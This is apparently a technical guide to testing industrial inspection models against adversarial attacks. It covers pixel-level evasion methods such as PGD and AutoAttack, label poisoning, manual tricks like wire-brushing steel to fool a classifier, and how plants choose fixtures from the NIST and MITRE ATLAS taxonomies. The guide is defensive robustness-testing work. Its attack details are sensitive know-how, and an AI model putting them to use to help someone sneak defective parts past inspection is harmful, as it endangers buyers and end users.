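Some inspection models are object detectors, which draw a box around each defect and name its type. The broadest recent comparison of attacks on object detectors, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026), tested seven detectors on everyday photographs rather than images of parts. It measured mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, names them wrongly or draws boxes where there is nothing. The strongest attack, OSFD, changed pixels by at most about 7 of the 255 brightness steps and cut the mAP of six detectors by 67% to 99%.

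The seventh detector, DINO (a different network from DINOv2), lost only 15% to 40%. However, Winter and colleagues built the attacks on older detectors and tried the resulting images on DINO, rather than building an attack on DINO itself. An outsider who had to guess which model a factory uses would be in a similar position, so a newer detector may offer some protection against them, though it might offer none against an insider with the model file.

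In a factory the objects would be defects, so the type of error matters more than the fall in mAP. An attack that erases a box could let a defect escape, while one that invents a box would cause a false reject. OSFD works partly by creating false detections, so a 90% fall in mAP could mean many false rejects and few escapes. A dishonest supplier would most want an attack that makes objects vanish, but Winter and colleagues did not test any designed specifically for that because they found no recent one with public code.

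Time would also be a problem for an intruder, because OSFD took 44 seconds per image on a graphics card. At that rate, altering all 36 images of one Bosch injector needle would take 26 minutes, and the needle would have left the station long before then. The intruder could instead prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to every image. The one attack of this kind in the comparison, PhantomSponges, lowered mAP by only 2% to 19%. It is designed to make the detector report objects that don't exist, and the extra boxes also slow the detector down. On a line with a fixed time per part, the delay might do more damage than the wrong boxes.

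### Poisoned training data

A saboteur who can reach the training data can attack an inspection model without altering images on the line. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the Finnish research centre VTT, tested this on a popular object detector trained with images from industrial steel production. The researchers tried to make the detector misjudge how critical a defect is, get its size wrong, or miss it.

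The researchers compared altering the labels with altering the images. Wrong labels could make the detector seriously misjudge size and criticality, even when they affected less than 12% of the training data. Altered images had little effect, even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the examples in a class. Write access to the labels would therefore have helped an attacker far more than write access to the images in this experiment, though that may not hold for every detector or every way of altering images.

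A saboteur would struggle to change 12% of the training labels unnoticed. In the NEU steel classifier's training set of 1,259 images, that would be 151 labels. If an inspector independently relabelled 50 images chosen at random, the sample would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 2% of the labels were wrong, the chance would fall to 64%. A wrong label would not prove sabotage, because honest annotators also make mistakes, and crazing looks much like rolled-in scale. A test set with trusted labels would be a second safeguard, provided that the saboteur could not change those labels too.

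### From an altered image to an escape

In the laboratory, an attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong score or class. On a production line, several things could still stop a defective part from escaping, and few of the experiments include any of them.

Image processing can weaken an attack by accident. Winter and colleagues tested the AFOG attack on a detector with an mAP of 80.3% on unaltered photographs. The attack resized each photograph before altering it, and at that size mAP fell to 13.2%. When they restored the altered photographs to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.6%, recovering about four fifths of the loss. Khan and Krawczyk use a similar effect as a defence. They create eight views of the image, each shifted by up to 7 pixels, and take the median score for each patch. On its own, this raised the AUROC of their attacked detector on MVTec AD from 25.8% to 53.7%.

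A plant should not count on such effects, because an attacker who knows the processing can build it into the attack. Khan and Krawczyk's adaptive attack averaged its gradients over ten random shifts for this reason. The effects may still defeat an attack designed for images already resized for the network if the attacker has to insert it earlier, between the camera and the computer.

Physical changes to a part face more obstacles, and there is less evidence about them. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their comparison because success depends on printing, lighting and camera angle, which they could not standardise. Khan and Krawczyk also left physical changes to future work. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about attacks by suppliers, who may be the most plausible attackers on an inspection line.

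The threshold determines whether an attack causes missed defects or false rejections. Suppose that under attack a detector still catches a share *t* of the defective parts and passes a share *s* of the sound ones. If we pick one defective and one sound part at random, the chance that the defective part scores above the threshold and the sound one does not is *t* × *s*. In every such pair the defective part has the higher score, so *t* × *s* cannot exceed the AUROC. If PatchCore's AUROC of 3.9% on MVTec AD held for a single product, and the plant's threshold passed half of the attacked sound parts, the detector would catch at most 7.8% of the attacked defective ones. With a low enough threshold, the same detector would reject every part, which would stop the line but let no defective parts through.

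Operators at Siemens recheck circuit boards that fail inspection, so they can rescue a sound board that an attack has caused to fail, but they never see a defective board that has passed. The steel classifier's rule is safer in this respect because it sends uncertain predictions to a person, whichever class the model predicts.

A person who looks at the part itself won't see changes that exist only in the image, and someone who looks at the altered image on a screen may still see the crack. In *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning*, Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) compare people and machines in industrial work, and rate machines as fully prone to fraud and adversarial attacks and people as only partly so. They also suggest that people and machines work together to detect attacks. But a person who judges the part correctly may not notice that anyone has tampered with the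 image. In Winter and colleagues' experience, people could hardly see the changes made by several of the attacks.

### Attacks on record

None of these experiments shows that anyone attacks factories. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates, separates real incidents from exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test or demonstrate its weaknesses. In two of the incidents, criminals deceived systems that rely on camera images, and both systems were checking faces.

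In the first case, two people in China hijacked the camera input of a facial-recognition check to get into a local government's tax system. They set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients, collecting $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. In the second case, a man in the United States filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained forged driving licences showing him in wigs, then wore the matching wig in each selfie that the identity service ID.me compared with the licence. He collected at least $3.4 million and was sentenced in 2023 to six years and nine months in prison.

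These cases show that people will deceive cameras when there is enough money in it, and that their methods can be crude. In MITRE's account of the second case, the attackers used stolen identities, forged documents and wigs, not calculated changes to pixel values. Research on real phishing pages also suggests that attackers use crude methods. The nearest equivalents in a factory would be replaying the image of a good part or painting over a crack. A test programme built only around 8-step pixel changes would miss both.

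The exercises in the catalogue are closer to the laboratory work. In 2020 MITRE's own testers used physical means to fool a commercial face-identification service. In the same year a Microsoft team used an automated system to keep altering an image until a new product, designed to run AI on local devices as smart cameras do, misclassified it. In 2025 the company Skyld gained full access to models it recovered from the Google Photos app for Android, some of which were stored without encryption. If a camera maker stored inspection models as carelessly, the white-box assumption behind many robustness tests would be quite realistic.

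Neither these cases nor the experiments described above include a confirmed attack on a factory's inspection model. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because MITRE's catalogue does not list every attack, and many of its recent entries concern language models and software agents. A supplier who disguised bad parts would be more likely to appear in a court case or a recall investigation than in a catalogue of AI attacks.

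Surveys of practitioners don't fill the gap either. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found them poorly equipped to protect machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 practitioners and noted how little was known about attacks on systems in use. Neither study focused on inspection, and both predate many of the models discussed here. The NTNU and VTT researchers describe data poisoning as the machine-learning security risk that most concerns industry, but companies can worry about an attack even if it is rare.

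### Rare or unseen?

Attacks on inspection models may simply be rare. Anyone who takes over a smart camera has simpler options than a subtle perturbation, and a dishonest supplier can forge a test certificate without knowing anything about the customer's model. Experimenting on the model instead uses up real parts, and each failed attempt risks drawing attention.

Attacks may also go unrecognised. A defective part that gets through because of an attack looks like any other defect that inspection missed. Engineers investigating it would probably suspect a worn tool, a dirty lens or a weak model before tampering, and a company that did find tampering would have little reason to publish it. ID.me and the California authorities eventually identified the false claims, but a bearing that fails two years after delivery may leave much less evidence to trace.

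Some people certainly have a motive to attack inspection models. *FPIC* (2022), which presents a data set of circuit-board images, discusses optical inspection as a way to find counterfeit boards and boards that someone has maliciously modified. Counterfeits include components whose suppliers misrepresent their function or performance, and products made from stolen designs. Somebody gains if an inspection model misses a counterfeit or a malicious change. *FPIC* also notes that malicious changes to whole boards have only recently attracted attention, whereas researchers have studied tampered chips extensively.

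A plant could collect some evidence of its own by investigating its escapes. If it found no tampering in 300 of them, it could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that tampering caused no more than about 1% of escapes. This limit assumes that the investigators would recognise every case of tampering. If they would recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. To recognise tampering, they would need the original part, the image the model received, and preferably a second image that had not passed through the same network.

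Calculated pixel attacks seem to go unreported because they are rare, since anyone in a position to carry one out usually has easier options. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that suppliers rarely disguise defects. People were polishing and painting over defects long before machine learning, and doing so requires no access to the model.

Even if a plant doesn't know the attack rate, it can work out how often attacks would have to succeed to justify testing. Suppose testing costs €20,000 a year and an escape caused by an attack costs €50,000 (both figures are invented). Testing would pay for itself if it prevented one such escape every two and a half years. For a maker of safety-critical parts, where one escape could lead to a recall costing millions, even a very small chance of attack might be enough. For a maker of cheap fasteners it probably wouldn't be, unless the same tests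 revealed weaknesses that matter without an attacker.

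## Choosing fixtures from published attack taxonomies

A plant testing its inspection model has to choose which attacks to use. Published taxonomies are a good starting point because they include attacks that a quality engineer may never have heard of. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by type, while MITRE's ATLAS lists the steps that attackers take. Neither contains ready-made tests, so the plant has to turn their entries into fixtures itself.

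### The NIST taxonomy

The current edition of NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. It treats predictive AI, which includes inspection models, separately from generative AI. It sorts attacks on predictive models by when they happen (during training or after deployment) and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows.

The taxonomies distinguish three attacker goals. An availability breakdown keeps people from using the system promptly and reliably. An integrity violation makes the model produce wrong outputs that the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. Passing a defective part (an escape) and rejecting a good one (a false reject) are both integrity violations. False rejects are still integrity violations if there are enough of them to stop the line, because the model itself keeps working.

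Each class of attack has an identifier. NISTAML.022 is evasion, which means altering the input to a finished model, and NISTAML.025 is black-box evasion. The index for predictive AI contains 15 identifiers, only one of which is for supply-chain attacks.

The most useful part of the taxonomy for a plant is a diagram that links each class of attack to the capabilities an attacker needs. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker adds a pattern to the training data so that the model makes an error whenever that pattern appears later. The attacker must control both the training data and the images on the production line, so a plant can ask whether anyone controls both.

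Vassilev and colleagues leave out ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around a model, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk. They also do not aim to be exhaustive, in a field that produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS groups its entries under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as reconnaissance. Each tactic contains techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim, and many techniques have sub-techniques. In release 2026.07, each technique has a maturity rating and one or more platform tags (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", for ordinary company systems).

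MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the ratings. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it. These are the current entries that matter most for inspection:

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Platform | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Keeps a model from recognising what its input contains | Predictive | Realized |
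| AML.T0041 Physical Environment Access | Changes the scene where the data are collected | Predictive, generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0043 Craft Adversarial Data | Alters an input to produce a chosen effect | Predictive | Realized |
| AML.T0043.000 White-Box Optimization | Computes the change with full access to the model | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0043.001 Black-Box Optimization | Computes the change from the model's answers | Predictive | Demonstrated |
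| AML.T0043.002 Black-Box Transfer | Computes the change on a similar model | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0043.003 Manual Modification | Changes the input by hand, often by trial and error | Predictive | Realized |
| AML.T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds the pattern that a poisoned model reacts to | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0008.003 Physical Countermeasures | Obtains stickers, disguises, laser pointers or light bulbs | Enterprise | Demonstrated |

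Craft Adversarial Data is rated Realized, but only one of its five sub-techniques, Manual Modification, has that rating. An engineer who read only the parent entry might conclude that criminals already compute pixel changes, a conclusion that the sub-technique ratings do not support.

A rating can also be too low. Physical Countermeasures, which covers disguises, is rated only Demonstrated, although MITRE's list of real incidents includes the case of a man who wore wigs to match forged driving licences. The editors presumably filed that case under another technique. Some ratings also cover several kinds of AI. Training Data Poisoning is rated Realized for predictive, generative and agentic systems together, so the incidents behind the rating may have involved chatbots rather than vision models.

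Filtering by platform can also hide relevant entries. For example, Physical Countermeasures, which covers stickers and light bulbs, is tagged only Enterprise, so a filter for predictive AI excludes it.

### A selection procedure

A plant can get from these lists to a set of fixtures in five steps.

1. Strike out every class that none of the plant's attackers could mount or would gain from. Write down the reason, because a change such as a new remote-maintenance link may bring the class back.
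2. Separate the attacks that altered images can test from those that need a check on data or procedures. Evasion belongs to the first group, and poisoning, model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and supply-chain attacks to the second.
3. For each image attack that remains, choose a method, a norm and a budget.
4. Rank the resulting fixtures by the harm a successful attack would do and by how plausible the attack is.
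5. Record what the fixtures leave uncovered.

Suppose a stamping plant uses the steel classifier to check hot-rolled sheet from a mill. In this invented example, a contractor labels the training images, the plant built the model on a network it downloaded, and nobody outside the plant can send images to the model. A different plant would strike out different classes. Steps 1 and 2 give the following result for the 15 NIST identifiers.

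| NIST class | Decision | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025) | Test with images | The mill, an insider and an intruder could all influence images |
| Data poisoning (.013), targeted poisoning (.024), clean-label poisoning (.012) | Check the data | Have an inspector relabel a random sample; look for odd images with correct labels |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023), clean-label backdoor (.021) | Check the data | The attacker would need access to both the training data and the steel, for example a mill that bribes the contractor |
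| Model poisoning (.011, .026, .051) | Check procedures | Compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's |
| Model extraction (.031) | Check procedures | Log and limit queries |
| Reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Strike out | These reveal facts about the training images, which are already public |
| Energy-latency (.014) | Strike out | The network does almost the same amount of work for every image |

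Some of these checks are weak. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but a publisher could have poisoned the model beforehand. Limiting queries also does little to stop someone from training a close copy on the public steel images.

Whether the last two rows apply depends on the model and its data. A plant with confidential product images would keep the privacy attacks. A plant whose detector outputs bounding boxes would keep the energy-latency attacks, because attacks like PhantomSponges can slow it down.

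### Choosing the method, norm and budget

Only two of the 15 identifiers lead to attacked images, but they cover very different attacks. ATLAS's sub-techniques help to divide them up.

The norm should match what the attacker can change. The ℓ∞ norm suits an intruder who alters the whole image slightly. The ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels that change by any amount, is better for a supplier, who is more likely to alter a small area a lot. For lighting, the tester can limit the brightness directly instead of using a norm.

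The budget should reflect what constrains the attacker. An intruder who controls the camera link could replace the whole image, so a limit of 8 grey steps makes sense only if someone might look at the images later. The plant could show altered images to its inspectors and set the budget just below the smallest change they notice. On rough steel, this threshold might be more than 8 steps.

The attack method has to suit the plant's decision rule. The steel classifier accepts a sheet only if its confidence in "scratches" is at least 0.90. Some attacks search for the smallest change that alters the class, so they stop when the confidences in the top two classes are about equal. Neither confidence can then be much above 0.50, so every altered image goes to a person and the fixture records no escapes. An attack that uses the whole budget to raise the confidence in "scratches" might get the same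 images accepted.

The rule also suggests an attack that needs no computing. The plant tolerates scratches but rejects patches, so a mill with patchy steel could drag a wire brush across it and hope the classifier reports scratches. A tester can imitate this by drawing thin bright lines on the images. Ten lines, each one pixel wide and 200 pixels long, change at most 2,000 of the 40,000 pixels, or 5%. If the steel has a brightness of 120 and a line has 200, the change is 80 steps, ten times the 8-step budget. A model could therefore resist every change of up to 8 steps and still fail this test.

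The table lists six possible fixtures in order of priority. The first five use the 90 held-out images of patches and rolled-in scale, and the last uses the 45 images of scratches.

| Priority | Fixture | Attacker | ATLAS entry | Method and limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added scratches | Mill | Manual Modification | Up to ten bright lines in 100 random arrangements; at most 5% of pixels |
| 2 | Covered defect | Mill | Manual Modification | Dark or blurred areas like oil stains, in 100 positions; at most 10% of pixels |
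| 3 | Changed lighting | Insider | Physical Environment Access | Search for the worst brightness, from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal |
| 4 | Attack from a copy | Intruder without the model file | Black-Box Transfer | 20 PGD steps on a copy trained on public images; 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
| 5 | Full-knowledge attack | Intruder with the model file | White-Box Optimization | 20 PGD steps towards "scratches" from five random starts; 8/255 in ℓ∞ |
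| 6 | Forced rejects | Intruder with the model file | White-Box Optimization | As above, but from "scratches" towards "patches" |

An image counts as a failure if any arrangement, position, brightness or starting point gets it past the decision rule. For the first five fixtures, the plant could keep the invented limit of one accepted image in 90. The added-scratches fixture needs 9,000 passes through the model, and the full-knowledge attack needs 9,000 steps, each somewhat slower than a pass. Either should take minutes on a graphics card, so the cost of computing is no reason to drop one. (Whether to store the attacked images or recompute them for each new model is a separate choice.)

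The attack from a copy also helps check the full-knowledge attack. Both have the same budget, so the full-knowledge attack could have used any image that succeeds in the attack from a copy. If the attack from a copy succeeds on an image where the full-knowledge attack failed, the full-knowledge attack is too weak and the robustness score it produces is too high.

### Ranking by harm and plausibility

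The plant can estimate harm from the relative cost of its errors. Suppose again that an escape costs 100 times as much as a false reject. A mill that gets 20 bad sheets accepted does as much damage as 2,000 false rejects. An intruder who forces 500 good sheets to be rejected before somebody stops the line does a quarter of that damage, so forced rejects come last. They would move up the list if nobody noticed until 3,000 good sheets had been rejected.

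Plausibility is harder to judge. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that an attacker will take whichever route to the goal needs the fewest resources, and that human effort should count as a resource alongside computing and queries. The research literature is little help in estimating these resources. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning they found at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

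Their analysis of a 2021 contest shows why counting queries is not enough. Competitors had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. A mill has similar knowledge of steel, but if it could try only one sheet a week, 320 attempts would take about six years. It could speed this up by sending many differently treated sheets in one delivery, if it learned which ones passed.

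The main reason for putting added scratches first is that someone can make them with a wire brush in a few minutes, without access to the model. The full-knowledge attack requires a break-in, a copy of the model file and a programmer. MITRE's ratings support this order, since Manual Modification is rated Realized and the computed attacks only Demonstrated. But the ratings cover all industries, so they deserve less weight than the plant's own knowledge of its suppliers.

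The record of uncovered risks should be specific. For this plant it would include the following:

- An intruder could replay an old image of scratched steel. The model would classify that image correctly, so no robustness test can detect the attack. The plant could look for repeated frames instead.
- Someone could lower the 0.90 confidence limit.
- A backdoor could respond to a pattern that no tester has thought of trying.
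- Lines drawn on an image may not look like real brush marks under the plant's lamps, so the first two fixtures need confirmation on real steel.
- An attacker could combine methods, for example by brushing the steel and also changing the light.

### Does covering a taxonomy cover the risk?

For the steel plant, the share of a taxonomy that a test programme covers would be an almost meaningless measure of the programme. Thirteen of the 15 NIST identifiers lead to a data check, a procedural check or a reason for excluding the class. The plant could therefore deal with 87% of the list without attacking any images, and miss the mill's most obvious way of cheating.

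The percentage depends on how finely Vassilev and colleagues divided each subject. Model poisoning has three identifiers because it appears under availability, integrity and supply chain. Physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, have no identifier of their own. The paper discusses them within white-box evasion, so one identifier covers both a sticker and an invisible change to 40,000 pixels.

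Even within one narrow taxonomy entry, the result depends on the choice of attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually present each new gradient-based attack as better than earlier ones, but compare them using different settings and numbers of passes through the model. This makes the comparisons too optimistic and sometimes biased. A plant that chooses an attack based on the paper that introduced it may choose a weak one and still be able to record evasion as tested.

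Another problem with using ATLAS as a yardstick is that it keeps adding techniques with little relevance to a camera on a production line. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that expanded coverage of language models and AI agents. Among the entries numbered up to AML.T0044, nine date from 2026. None of the nine applies only to predictive AI, and the two that include it concern running up computing costs. All five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data date from May 2021.

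In September 2025, ATLAS had 112 entries (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques). If a plant covered ten of them and MITRE then added 45 about chatbots and agents, the plant's coverage would fall from 9% to 6% even though its risk had not changed. Counting only entries on predictive AI would avoid most of this fall, but it would also exclude the entry on stickers and light bulbs.

Taxonomies also describe attacks on models, but the model is only part of the system that accepts a steel sheet. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines. A forged mill certificate that exempts a delivery from inspection, for example, would let defective sheets bypass the steel classifier without any attack on the model.

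Covering a taxonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for covering the risk. Taxonomies are still useful for finding omissions. An engineer who has thought only about altered images may read the entries on poisoning and realise that nobody checks the labelling contractor's work. Engineers should measure coverage against the plant's own list of attackers and what each could do, and use the taxonomies to extend that list.

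### Simple tricks or worst-case attacks?

The order of the six fixtures is based on the assumption that crude attacks are more likely than computed ones. The best evidence for this comes from phishing, where criminals imitate the web pages of banks and other companies. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector examines images of web pages and, like the steel classifier, sends uncertain cases to people.

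Vassilev and colleagues report that the researchers started from 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, and did not seem to have used optimisation. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages, gives counts for several of the tricks: an altered style of company name appeared in 25 pages, cropping in 20, a missing logo in 13, a stretched logo in 11 and masking in three.

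Dividing 100 by 4,600 to get about 2% does not give the attack rate. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. They explain that most were just unlike the training data and that they looked closely at only a small subset of the rest. They also had to infer the attackers' methods from the finished pages because they could not ask the attackers.

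A more serious limitation is that the study covered only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attack that caused the detector to classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence would not have reached the analysts. Optimisation is particularly good at producing that kind of result, so the study could have missed successful computed attacks even if they were common. It would also have missed the most successful crude attacks. The study shows that criminals use simple tricks against a working image-based detector, but not how often they use anything else. The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

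Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Deepfakes require machine learning, but they differ from small changes computed against a particular model.

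*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks matter little in practice against systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or freely query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so many of the changes an attack computes cannot be made to real traffic. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

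This argument applies well to a steel mill, which has no access to the model and can change the surface only in ways physics allows. It applies less well to an intruder on the camera link, who can set each pixel independently and could train a copy of the model on public images.

Worst-case attacks are also worth running even if nobody expects to see them, because weak tests have misled researchers before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them with stronger attacks. Those seven had looked good largely because they hid their gradients. A plant that tested only ten kinds of stain could make a similar mistake by training its model to recognise those ten.

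A computed attack can also stand in for a patient attacker who works by trial and error. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best, and that the gradient mainly makes the search faster. The paper assumes this rather than showing it experimentally, and the assumption is more plausible for software, where an attacker can test thousands of files, than for a mill that has to send steel for each attempt.

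The two kinds of test cover different changes, so neither can replace the other. A computed attack within 8 grey steps doesn't cover a brush mark of 80 steps, and a test with brush marks leaves out faint patterns spread over the whole image. If the steel plant had time for only one fixture, added scratches would be the better choice, since the mill has a motive and needs no special access. With time for two, the plant should add the full-knowledge attack, which is less likely to happen but searches far more of the possible changes within its limit.

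The plant could also repeat the phishing study on its own images. Inspectors could easily look for brush marks, stains and strange crops in the images that the steel classifier sends to a person. They should also examine a random sample of confidently accepted sheets, because a successful attack would end up there.

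## Stored images, recomputed attacks and physical test pieces

After choosing which attacks to test, a plant has to decide what form each fixture takes. A stored fixture is a set of attacked images that the plant makes once and replays unchanged on every model version. In a recomputed fixture, the harness optimises the attack again against each version. A physical fixture is a real object or imaging condition, such as a marked part or a changed lamp, that the plant sets up in front of the camera.

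A pass means something different for each type of fixture. A model that passes a stored fixture handles those images correctly, but other images within the same budget might still fool it. A pass on a recomputed fixture means that one attack, with one group of settings, found too few errors to exceed the limit, which is good evidence of robustness only if the attack is strong. A pass on a physical fixture means that the whole line, including its lamps, lens and decision rule, handled those pieces correctly under the conditions tested. Most of the evidence on all three types comes from laboratory experiments with everyday photographs and household objects.

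### Replaying old attacks on a new model

Suppose the steel plant attacks version 1 of its classifier, and the classifier labels 30 of the 90 images of patches and rolled-in scale as scratches. The plant stores those 30 attacked images. A month later it trains version 2 on the same data from a different random start and replays the stored images. Version 2 labels none of them as scratches, so the engineers conclude that they have fixed the weakness. But when someone runs the attack against version 2 itself, it also labels 30 of the 90 images as scratches.

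A model with a two-pixel input shows how this can happen. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, each at most 8 grey steps in either direction. The model rejects the part if its score is above zero.

- Version 1: score = 10 + *a* + *b*
- Version 2: score = 10 + *a* − *b*

The best attack on version 1 darkens both pixels by 8 steps, which lowers the score to −6. The altered image scores 10 on version 2, the same as the unaltered image. But version 2 is equally vulnerable to a different attack, since darkening the first pixel and brightening the second lowers its score to −6.

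Networks usually share some weaknesses, so adversarial examples made against one often fool another. This transferability is only partial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using a network trained on attacked photographs. A seven-step attack on the network itself, which could change each pixel value by at most 8 grey steps, reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they computed the attack against a second copy, trained separately in the same way, the first network was 64.2% accurate on the resulting images. If the two copies were successive versions of a factory's model, replaying stored attack images would make robust accuracy appear to rise from about 50% to 64%, even though the training method had not improved.

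The gap was larger for images computed against a version trained only on unaltered photographs. The adversarially trained network scored 86.0% on these images, compared with 87.3% without an attack. A plant might see a similar result if it introduced adversarial training in version 2 and tested it on version 1's images. Version 2 would be more robust than version 1, but the replay would overstate its robust accuracy by 36 points.

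Storing only the images that fooled version 1 makes the comparison even less fair, because version 1 scores 0% on them and no later version can do worse.

The replay still shows that 30 known failures have not returned, which is the purpose of a regression test in software engineering. Because the images never change, a different result must come from the model or the software around it. A replay can therefore also reveal that a library update has altered the resizing. If version 2 accepts a stored image, the failure is as real as one found by a new attack.

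The plant should round the attacked images to whole grey steps, save them without lossy compression and check that the saved files still fool version 1. JPEG compression can erase changes of a few grey steps.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual choice for a recomputed fixture. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. It works as follows:

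1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the most damaging image found along the way.

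In symbols, with Π for the projection, each repetition computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(y, f(xₜ))))

Suppose a pixel starts at 123 and has to stay between 112 and 128. If the step size is 2 and the gradient always makes the pixel darker, it moves to 121, 119, 117, 115 and 113. The next step would take it to 111, so the projection sets it to 112. To get bad steel accepted, the tester replaces the correct class in the loss with "scratches" and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss.

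*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the fast gradient sign method, which uses the whole budget in one step, underestimates how vulnerable a model can be. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with 20. Seven steps of 2 grey levels cover only 14 levels, so a pixel that starts at one end of its 16-level range cannot reach the other.

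Running an attack from several random starts also makes it stronger. On a network for handwritten digits, 40 steps from one start left an accuracy of 93.2%, while 100 steps from each of 20 starts left 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a few images from 100,000 starting points each and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but this did not hold for many of the defended models that other researchers built later.

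### AutoAttack and attacks that only query

PGD can fail because of its fixed step size or its usual loss, cross-entropy, according to Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and then resumes from the best image so far.
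- **APGD with a ratio loss** uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all.

On one defended model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the ratio-loss attack and FAB each reduced it to zero. A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported that the model was extremely robust. On another defended model, FAB did not reduce accuracy at all, while Square Attack, the strongest of the four, reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

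A plant may have to adapt AutoAttack before using it. Its ratio loss divides by a difference that includes the third-highest class score, so it cannot work on a two-class network such as Bosch's straight-or-bent classifier. AutoAttack also counts every wrong class as a success. If it makes the steel classifier mistake "patches" for "rolled-in scale", robust accuracy falls, but the system rejects the sheet either way. The plant can measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, but it still needs PGD aimed at "scratches" to estimate escapes.

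Testers cannot get gradients from some models, such as those a camera maker sells inside a sealed device. Square Attack can still work if the device accepts image files and reports its confidence. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the loss rises and otherwise undoes it, using up to 5,000 queries per image. The 90 steel images would need at most 450,000 queries, which would take 12.5 hours on a device that handles ten images a second. If the device reports only "accept" or "reject", the tester cannot measure small changes in the loss, and needs either an attack that works from decisions alone or adversarial images made on a copy of the model.

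### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. PGD then fails and a weak model appears strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three causes: operations without a usable gradient, randomness in the model or its preprocessing, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

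Inspection systems can mask gradients without anyone intending a defence. If the software rounds pixel values before the network sees them, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and PGD stays at its starting point. An overconfident model can have the same effect, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Croce and Hein attacked a model in which nearly all gradient values were zero. Dividing its class scores by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

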